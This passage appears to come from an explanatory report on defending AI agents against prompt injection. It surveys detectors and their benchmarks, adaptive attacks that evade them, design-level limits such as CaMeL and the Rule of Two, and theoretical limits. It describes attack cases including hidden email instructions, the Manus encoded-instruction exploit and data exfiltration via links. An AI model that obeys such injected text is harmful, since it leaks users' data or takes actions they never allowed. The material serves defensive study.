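To train such a classifier, researchers collect malicious and harmless texts and label each one. The classifier gives every text a score s between 0 and 1, and training minimises

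L = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s),

where y is 1 for a malicious text and 0 for a harmless one. If a malicious newsletter scores 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. If it scores 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and training pushes the score up. Meta added another term intended to reduce mistakes on text unlike the training data.

The operator then sets a threshold and treats every text that scores above it as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. In Meta's tests, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 97.5 per cent of attacks and the smaller one 88.7 per cent. The original PromptGuard caught 21.2 per cent.

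The area under the curve (AUC), a popular summary measure, does not show that improvement. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The original PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.987, slightly better than the 0.980 of the version that caught more than four times as many attacks. A buyer therefore needs to know how many attacks a detector catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

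Meta's figures come from a private test in English that covered only explicit jailbreak techniques, the kind that PromptGuard 2 is designed to catch. They don't measure how well PromptGuard 2 detects an injection that looks like a normal request.

### Who makes them

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) surveyed the market in the summer of 2024 and found 13 products, nine proprietary and four open-source. The two groups offered similar features. The open-source tools had problems with outdated documentation and code, while some proprietary suppliers published so little that Palit and Woods had to work from press releases.

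The table lists six examples, some of which were not in that survey.

| Product | Supplier | What it provides | Open source | Supplier also trains general-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and LlamaFirewall | Meta | A classifier, and a toolkit that adds checks on reasoning and code | Yes | Yes |
| NeMo Guardrails | Nvidia | A framework for writing rules that block or change inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
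| LLM Guard | Protect AI | A library that scans for injections and unwanted content | Yes | No |
| Lakera Guard | Lakera | A scanning service, online or on the customer's own servers | No | No |
| Prompt Shields | Microsoft | A scanning service in Microsoft's cloud | No | Yes |
| Model Armor | Google | A scanning service in Google's cloud | No | Yes |

Four of the six detectors come from companies that also train models, so detector suppliers and model developers aren't simply rivals. Meta's PromptGuard still counts as an independent tool when it protects an OpenAI model, because Meta can't retrain that model.

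A company can run an open-source detector on its own machines and adapt it to its needs. An attacker can also download the same detector and test attacks against it in private.

### Fewer than one real alarm in a hundred

Because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, most alarms from even an accurate detector will be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 documents are malicious, and a detector catches 95 per cent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will catch 95 attacks and miss 5, but it will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so fewer than 1 per cent of its 10,094 alarms will be real.

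If r is the share of attacks caught, f the share of harmless documents flagged and b the share of all documents that are malicious, then

share of alarms that are real = r b / (r b + f (1 − b)).

If one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless documents, only 0.94 per cent of its alarms are real. In a million documents, catching every attack would add only five real alarms, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would remove about 9,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless documents.

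If people review the alarms, they will spend nearly all their time on harmless documents and may stop looking carefully. If the application blocks flagged documents automatically, the agent becomes less useful. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, an agent that reads 50 harmless documents for one task has about a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

One remedy is to send only flagged documents to a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the two would probably share many mistakes, since a harmless email that resembles an attack may trigger both.

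### The Palit benchmark

Palit and Woods tested only 7 of the 13 products in their study, because most of the proprietary suppliers didn't take part. The seven were Lakera Guard, Prompt Shields, Calypso AI's Moderator and the open-source LLM Guard, Rebuff, Vigil and LangKit. The benchmark has 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless, for four imaginary applications, including a banking assistant and a French translator.

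Lakera Guard and LLM Guard performed best overall. When the tools checked each prompt on its own, Lakera Guard caught 50.1 per cent of the attacks and flagged 5.7 per cent of the harmless prompts, taking 0.07 seconds per prompt. Prompt Shields and Moderator performed about as well but took 0.35 and 0.25 seconds. Rebuff flagged 68 per cent of the harmless prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt, far too long for a chatbot.

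Lakera Guard's alarms were correct 96.4 per cent of the time, largely because three-quarters of the prompts were attacks. At the same error rates, it would raise about 50 real alarms and 57,000 false ones in the example of a million documents. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Lakera, because Palit and Woods had made 30 of the harmless prompts resemble attacks. On an older public dataset, Lakera Guard caught 70.7 per cent of attacks and flagged only 0.7 per cent of harmless prompts, although some of the tools may have been trained on it.

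Accuracy, the share of all prompts labelled correctly, is just as misleading here. A program that called every prompt malicious would score 75.8 per cent, well above Lakera Guard's 60.8 per cent. For comparison, Palit and Woods had GPT-3.5 Turbo classify the prompts. It scored 84.8 per cent but flagged 43.8 per cent of the harmless ones as malicious.

The results also changed when Palit and Woods put the application's standing instructions in front of each prompt. Lakera Guard then caught about 71 per cent of attacks, but its false-alarm rate rose to 14 per cent.

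The benchmark is now two years behind the products. It is also static, and most of its prompts are ones a user might type into a chatbot, so it tests detection of direct injection better than detection of hostile emails.

### When attackers adapt to the detector

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open-weight models. Three of the defences were detectors, four changed the model's input (for example, by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text), and one fine-tuned the model on examples of attacks that had failed. Adaptive attacks beat each defence in more than half of the 100 test cases.

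One of the detectors, a classifier from Protect AI, caught 61 per cent of the original injections. After Zhan and colleagues adapted the attacks, it caught only 1 per cent on one agent and 10 per cent on the other. Fine-tuning initially reduced the attack success rate on one agent from 56 to 12 per cent, but the adaptive attack raised it above 50 per cent again.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the agent and the defence, which few real attackers would have against a closed product. They also tested each defence separately and didn't measure utility.

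Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported a larger study that October. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences:

- Four were ordinary detectors: Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard.
- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, also raise alarms, but they do it through a hidden test. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same action.
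- Three were trained models: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which is aimed at jailbreaks.
- Three relied on wording or marking the prompt differently: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which is also aimed at jailbreaks.

For the detectors, the main attacker was a program that used a language model to revise each attack. It had up to 800 tries in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios and received the detector's score after every try. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Attack success rates are per scenario, and the last column excludes scenarios where the attacker never succeeded.

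| Detector | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Only PIGuard did much against the adaptive attack, but with it the agent completed little more than half as many legitimate tasks, even though PIGuard's developers had specifically tried to reduce false alarms. PromptGuard hardly affected the agent's work, but it stopped few attacks of any kind. It did far worse here than in Meta's own test, probably because these injections weren't the explicit jailbreaks it looks for.

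The trained models did no better. Attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested and against Meta-SecAlign in 96 per cent of scenarios, compared with 100 per cent for the Llama model it was built from. Circuit Breakers failed to stop any of the jailbreaks it was tested on. Of the defences based on hidden tests, Data Sentinel failed every time, and MELON failed in 95 per cent of scenarios when the attacker knew how it worked. Attacks on the three prompt-based defences succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

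These results count against both approaches. Nasr and colleagues blame the trained models' failure on training attacks that were fixed or weak. They point out that with image classifiers, only training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful protection. OpenAI and the Berkeley group have since trained language models on much stronger attacks, and those models have held up far better, although they haven't been tested against Nasr and colleagues' attacker. But Data Sentinel's detector failed even though its developers had trained it in a contest with an attacker, so searching for attacks during training doesn't guarantee protection.

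Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, which makes them hard to detect. A classifier that is given only an email can't determine whether the user would want the agent to do what it asks, and a detector strict enough to flag such emails would also flag a colleague's legitimate request for a spreadsheet. Anthropic's action classifier has an advantage because it is also given the user's request.

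The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of detector. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no detector, a lower rate than against Gemini with three of the four detectors, and GPT-5 Mini completed 72.2 per cent of legitimate tasks. Adding PIGuard to GPT-5 Mini cut the attacker's success rate to 49 per cent but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 53.6 per cent.

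Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents with and without defences. Contestants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The success rate per submission was much lower, and it was sometimes higher with a detector than without one. On one Gemini model, 32.5 per cent of submissions worked with Protect AI's classifier and 12.8 per cent without it. Contestants differed greatly in skill and effort, so this doesn't show that the detector helped the attackers.

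Combining detectors may help, since an attack tuned to one may not get past another. Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to a single prompt-shield detector, which missed them all, but the complete set of detectors caught all 20. A real attacker would adapt to the complete set, though, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past several detectors used together.

### What detectors still offer

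A detector can be worth installing even if it misses some attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks.

Detectors also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the Gemini tests, the median number of tries before a success rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. The extra tries take only a little computing time if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system, but an attacker who has to send real emails to a company takes a greater risk, because every failed attempt may leave a record.

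Those records are a second benefit, because a security team can search them for earlier examples when a new kind of attack becomes public. Some tools also use past attempts to judge new ones. In one of Munirathinam's tests, prompt-shield blocked a message it would otherwise have let through, because ten earlier messages from the same source had scored just below the threshold. An attacker can read the tool's source code but can't see its records at a particular company. The attacker could still try to evade this check by switching to a new address.

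Operators can also update a detector quickly. Chennabasappa and colleagues designed LlamaFirewall so that anyone who can write a text pattern or a prompt for a language model can add a new check. Such a check could protect an agent while the developer works on a lasting fix, which took Microsoft about four months for EchoLeak. But somebody has to keep the tool up to date, and Palit and Woods found that development of Rebuff appeared to have stopped.

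Finally, a company can put one detector in front of many models, including older and cheaper ones with little training against injections. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard reduced the adaptive attacker's success on all four models by 26 to 39 percentage points, but its false alarms also reduced utility on all four by 19 to 35 points.

### A warning after the event

Even a correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late. In 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described how security researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that people can connect to their Gmail accounts. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus started to follow it, but a safeguard detected the danger, stopped the action and alerted the user.

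The researchers then disguised the instruction so that Manus would have to decode it. While decoding it, Manus ran the attacker's code on the server where the agent works, and only afterwards warned the user that the email was malicious. The code was a harmless test. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

A benchmark that only measured whether a detector recognised an attack would count a detection as a success even if it came too late to stop the harmful action. To protect the user, the application has to hold back each risky action until the check finishes, which is one reason a detector's speed matters. Salt Labs concluded that checks on prompts and model behaviour are necessary but not sufficient, and that security also has to cover what an agent does with its tools and the systems it can reach.

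## Can an agent be designed so that an injection does little harm?

Training and detectors both try to stop an injection from working. A design-level defence assumes that one will eventually work and uses ordinary software to limit what the agent can do afterwards. For example, if the mail tool can't send anything outside the company, the agent can't use it to email data to an attacker, however persuasive the injected newsletter is or however many the attacker sends.

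### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, fetch something private and send it to the stranger. If it lacks any one of them, this kind of theft fails.

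The email agent in the inbox example has all three as soon as it can send mail, because a mailbox holds both private messages and text from strangers. An agent can also leak data in less obvious ways, such as by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The companies fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

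They can't do this for users who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and the combination may complete the trifecta even if each tool is harmless alone. GitHub's tool completed it by itself because it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

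Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes things or communicates externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because a hijacked agent can do damage without sending anything out, for example by deleting files. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

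Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Restricting recipients is the most practical choice here, because the assistant can still summarise everything that arrives. OpenAI's logged-out mode for Atlas fits the rule by removing private data instead. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For instance, it could research on the open web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

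Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without looking, and that some agents run in the background, where nobody is available to approve them. The rule is also coarse, because it applies to a whole session. Once an agent with access to private data has read one newsletter, it needs approval for any email to someone not on its trusted list, even if nothing in that email came from the newsletter. A finer rule would require tracking each piece of data separately.

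### CaMeL on one email task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a way to design agents so that an injection does little harm. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

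1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address. The planning model never sees the email, so nothing in the email can add a step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the text came from and who may read it.
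3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. An injection could make it return the attacker's address, but couldn't make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter marks the address as derived from the email, and therefore as untrusted.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the mail tool. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

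The division between two models comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). His version had no tags, so it couldn't detect that an injection had replaced Bob's address with the attacker's. CaMeL's tags and policy check solve this problem.

The division may also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own device might be able to do it. The company that runs the planning model would then see the request but not the emails.

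### What AgentDojo measures

CaMeL's published results come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplied many of the figures for trained models and detectors. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

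40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases from 97 user tasks. The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The benchmark places the attacker's text where a stranger could put it, such as in the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Even with no attack, the best models at the time of publication completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks.

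With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and stopped every injection within its threat model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report these figures in their comparison of such systems, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the loss of utility should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

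Edoardo Debenedetti is the first author of both AgentDojo and CaMeL. The overlap is no reason to doubt the results, but it makes tests on tasks designed by other people more valuable.

### What CaMeL doesn't cover

CaMeL controls an agent's actions, and its developers say it doesn't cover attacks that change only the text the user reads. In the inbox example, it wouldn't keep the sentence about pineapple pizza out of the morning's summary, because the quarantined model would read the newsletter, follow the instruction in its last line and add the sentence. A more serious attacker could use the same weakness to give the user false information.

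CaMeL also has trouble when untrusted text must determine the next action. If the user asks the agent to deal with whatever the colleague needs, the planning model has to write its program without that information. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the resulting action, but people tire of these requests and may start approving all of them. Graphical interfaces pose a related problem, since an agent normally decides where to click after seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined vision model then reports which branch applies.

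Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's developers list as a burden on users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. The policies are also hard to transfer. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because the test's general-purpose set-up couldn't accommodate its interpreter and benchmark-specific policies without replacing the core of the defence.

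CaMeL's tracking of data also misses some leaks. Suppose a program visits an outside website only if a private file contains a certain word. The visit carries no private text, but the website's owner can infer whether the word is there. CaMeL's developers demonstrated one such indirect leak, and another in which the attacker causes an error and learns something from it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) partly attributes the problem to Python, whose error handling and other features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

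The tags also depend on a correct initial decision about what to trust. CaMeL and similar systems trust whatever the user enters, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text gives that text the user's own authority.

### FIDES and Progent

Two other systems from 2025 reduce some of these costs. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Its planner chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, while the software labels every piece of data. If a result z depends on x and y, then

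readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. Suppose the user and a colleague may read an email thread, and the user, the colleague and their manager may read a budget. A summary of both may then go to the colleague but not to the manager.

Under these rules, everything the planner does after reading untrusted text becomes untrusted too. FIDES avoids this by storing such text in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs information from the text, a quarantined model can provide it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker far less room than a paragraph, and the policies can account for the format.

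With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without them, practical attacks got through every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so the protection comes from the policy checks, not the planner's structure. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used o1. When Costa and colleagues turned the checks off, hiding and revealing data reduced utility by 6.3 per cent. These figures don't show whether FIDES loses less utility than CaMeL, because they use a different baseline. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises both systems for building the split between two models rigidly into their architecture.

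Progent, from Shi and colleagues, is easier to add to an existing agent because it only checks tool calls. A language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, and ordinary code blocks anything that isn't on the list. For a request to summarise the inbox, the list might include reading mail but not sending it. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

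Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 25.8 per cent of cases without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. Because Progent can widen its list during a task, they also tried an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step. It succeeded in 2.6 per cent of cases. They suspect that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

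Their study is small and not peer-reviewed, and their employer, LaunchSafe, builds its own products on this kind of defence. But they fairly criticise the whole field because most of the evidence for these systems comes from static attacks. Detectors and trained models also looked strong against static attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Nobody has yet run an attack of comparable strength against CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. Because wording cannot change a fixed rule, the attacker would have to do the damage with permitted actions, corrupt the policy or find a bug.

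AgentDojo may also make these systems look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) adds open-ended tasks and tool results that contain helpful instructions, which a good agent should follow, like the colleague's request for a spreadsheet. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on earlier benchmarks had trouble with it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL and Progent were among the systems tested, and that the problems included difficulty assigning the right policies and legitimate work being blocked.

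### An output filter with no leaks

The clearest result for ordinary code comes from a much simpler test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's standing instructions. A second language model tried to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and using the responses to improve the next round. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the chatbot and the attacker, with its safety filters off. The table shows when each of the nine configurations first had a leak scoring at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

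| Defence | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's input | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions, stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's input | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| Everything combined | None in 500 |
| Everything except the output filter | None in 500 |

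The output filter is a few lines of code that block any response containing text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the configurations that included it, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000. Without the filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.1, and each secret was worth 0.3, so no complete secret got out.

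The filter's perfect record is limited evidence of its security, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the model had paraphrased a secret, encoded it or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have missed it and the scoring program would have counted no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and their paper recommends the company's product by name.

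The task was also narrow. All the attacks were single, direct messages to a chatbot without tools, and the ranking of instructions was only stated in the prompt, whereas Wallace and colleagues trained a model to follow one. A filter can look for three known secrets, but it can't be given a list of everything in a mailbox that a stranger shouldn't see. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of the prompt, so that the model has none to reveal. This is their simplest recommendation and probably their most useful.

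### The layers around Gemini

Commercial products mix fixed rules with learned checks, which can be hard to tell apart in a list of safeguards. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes five layers of defence around the version of Gemini that browses websites, runs code and works with a user's files. The table separates the fixed rules from the learned checks.

| Part of the agent's work | Fixed rules | Learned checks |
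|---|---|---|
| Running code and browsing | Isolated virtual machines in Google's cloud | None described |
| Reading content and opening links | Limits on which addresses Gemini can open or send information to | Classifiers that scan pages, emails and files, plus checks at the level of the model |
| Running commands and editing files | Rules that let routine operations through quickly | A language model that judges ambiguous or risky commands |
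| Acting on websites and in apps | None described | A separate agent that compares each action with the user's request and the steps so far |
| Signing in | Saved passwords go straight into the sign-in field, out of the model's sight | Google doesn't specify how Gemini recognises when to hand over |

In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to find out why an electricity bill was so high. A fake promotional email in the inbox contains an instruction to send details from other emails to an outside link. A classifier may catch the instruction, and if it doesn't, the model may ignore it. If the model follows it, the limits on links may still stop the data from leaving.

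The fixed rules give less protection when an injected instruction misuses something the user has allowed, for example by switching to a different tariff on the electricity company's website. Protection then depends on the separate agent, which does much the same job as Anthropic's action classifier, and on the user, who is asked to confirm actions with serious consequences. The fixed rules mainly confine code and restrict where data can go, while learned checks decide whether a permitted action is the one the user wanted. The post describes nothing like CaMeL's tracking of where each value came from.

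Google publishes no attack success rates for these layers, separately or together. Having rules about links isn't enough to show that the layers work, since EchoLeak got past Microsoft's controls on links and images in Copilot.

### When the surrounding software fails

Software that limits an agent can also have bugs. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Either could let an injection run an attacker's code on the computer that hosted the agent. Microsoft fixed both before publishing the details.

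One flaw was in a search function that inserted text from the model into a line of code and then ran it, much as old websites did with database commands. The framework's programmers had foreseen the danger and added a list of forbidden terms, but the list was incomplete. In a demonstration with a hotel-search agent, one prompt opened a program on the host computer. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 10, the maximum. The fix adds a list of what the code may contain.

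The other flaw directly undid a design-level defence, the isolated sandbox in which Semantic Kernel can run an agent's code. A helper function copies files from the sandbox to the host. A programmer had mistakenly labelled this function as a tool the model could use, and it didn't check where it saved files. An injected instruction could therefore make the model copy a harmful file out of the sandbox to a place where the host would later run it. The main fix was to remove the label.

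Semantic Kernel wasn't the only case. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that untrusted web content could exploit a chain of weaknesses in AutoGen Studio, an open-source interface for prototyping agents.

In both Semantic Kernel flaws, the model worked as intended, but the software trusted its output too much. A programmer can find such a mistake by reading the code, and correcting it removes the flaw for everyone who upgrades. There is no single line of code to correct when a model tends to obey a cleverly worded email. But fixed rules are reliable only if they are complete and correctly written, and one error in a framework can affect every application built on it.

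### Who can build these limits

Developers can build limits into their own products, as Google does for Gemini and OpenAI does for Atlas. When they sell access to a model alone, the company that builds the application decides what the agent can access, and it can set those limits without the model's weights. The software company Red Hat recommends giving the agent narrow credentials, listing the tools it may use, checking the values it passes to them, and having each tool verify permission itself. For the inbox assistant, this could simply mean an account that can read mail but not send it.

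Framework developers can make safe settings the default for many applications at once. Meta suggests that tools could carry labels showing which of the three Rule of Two properties they have, so that software could detect a dangerous combination before the agent starts. Security vendors can sell a checkpoint like Progent's that sits between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint receives the name of each tool and the values passed to it, but no record of how the model arrived at them. It can therefore block an email to an unknown address, but it can't easily determine whether a familiar-looking value came from the user or from a stranger's newsletter.

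## Can training remove the problem completely?

Fixed software limits can't determine when an action the user has allowed is appropriate. In most agents, the model makes that decision. If training could make the model's judgement good enough, the detectors and limits around it would matter much less.

Whether training can "solve" prompt injection depends on what "solve" means. It could mean that no attack ever works, that attacks cost more than they earn, or that the losses are tolerable, as some card fraud is for banks.

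Suppose a criminal earns £50 from each hijacked mailbox and pays a tenth of a penny to send each email. The criminal makes a profit if more than one email in 50,000 works, so a model that resisted 99.9 per cent of them would still be worth attacking. Its users might accept the losses if the agent saved them enough time. A government that wants one journalist's messages doesn't need to make a profit, so some attacks would continue even if they lost money.

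### The missing boundary

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully repair a language model, because training only adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of the underlying model. He says only that there is a "good chance" that defenders will never stop every attack. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

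Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), add that every way of marking the boundary gives attackers something new to imitate. Attackers include delimiters if the application uses them, and claim a high rank if the model ranks instructions. Ordinary code can strip out forged delimiters, as StruQ does, but it can't strip out every false claim of authority.

A model might learn a boundary between sources that isn't built into it, just as it learns French grammar without anyone programming it in. But today's models don't tell sources apart reliably. In jailbreak tests, Ye and colleagues gave models forged reasoning that imitated the models' own style, and 61 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Only 10 per cent succeeded when another model rewrote the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument. These results are for particular models, and better training might change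 them.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to formalise the missing boundary between instructions and data as a theorem. They consider models that process trusted and untrusted text together, with no unforgeable record of which is which. They require that the model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to memory depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its wording or encoding.

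Their proof starts with the difficulty of telling the two kinds of text apart. Suppose a test has only the model's internal activity to go on, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ in that activity. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they look identical. At 0.98, even the best test would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Untrusted text also has to feed into the model's decisions, or the model couldn't answer a question about an email. And people can reword a request in endless ways, while training covers a finite number. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working purely inside such a model can guarantee the property they require.

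The proof is weaker than it looks. Its last step goes from "nothing guarantees the right behaviour on an unseen wording" to "the behaviour is wrong", which doesn't follow. Someone who has practised a finite number of sums may still add correctly every time. Pant and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. Their property is so strict that a rewording that raised the chance of a refusal from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent would violate it, though no attacker would gain anything. When they tried five kinds of attack on two small open-weight models, neither model obeyed the injected instructions.

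The theorem also doesn't rule out changing the architecture. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, a design that gives instruction and data tokens different internal representations, starting at the first layer, so an attacker can't type text that makes data tokens look like instruction tokens to the model. The model would still have to learn to treat the two kinds of token differently.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on wrappers, which are programs that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. A wrapper can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always turns similar prompts into similar rewrites. Safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones, so a wrapper that leaves all the safe ones unchanged must also leave some prompt exactly on the border unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out training. It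 doesn't rule out most commercial detectors either, because a detector can block one email and pass a nearly identical one.

### When the request might be genuine

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) describes a problem that a new architecture wouldn't solve. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help, because the agent needs to know whether the approval is real. An agent that ignored all such statements would resist forged approvals but also ignore genuine ones.

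The framework comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what it contains and on what authority it is shared. On this view, a prompt injection gives false information about one of these, such as a forged approval, and the resulting action would be right if that information were true.

Their theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the head of department approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it has this evidence. Since the evidence is the same, so is p, and

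p + (1 − p) = 1,

where p is the chance of paying the attacker and 1 − p is the chance of refusing the genuine claimant. The two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. An agent that pays 10 per cent of the time falls for 10 per cent of the forgeries and turns away 90 per cent of the honest claims.

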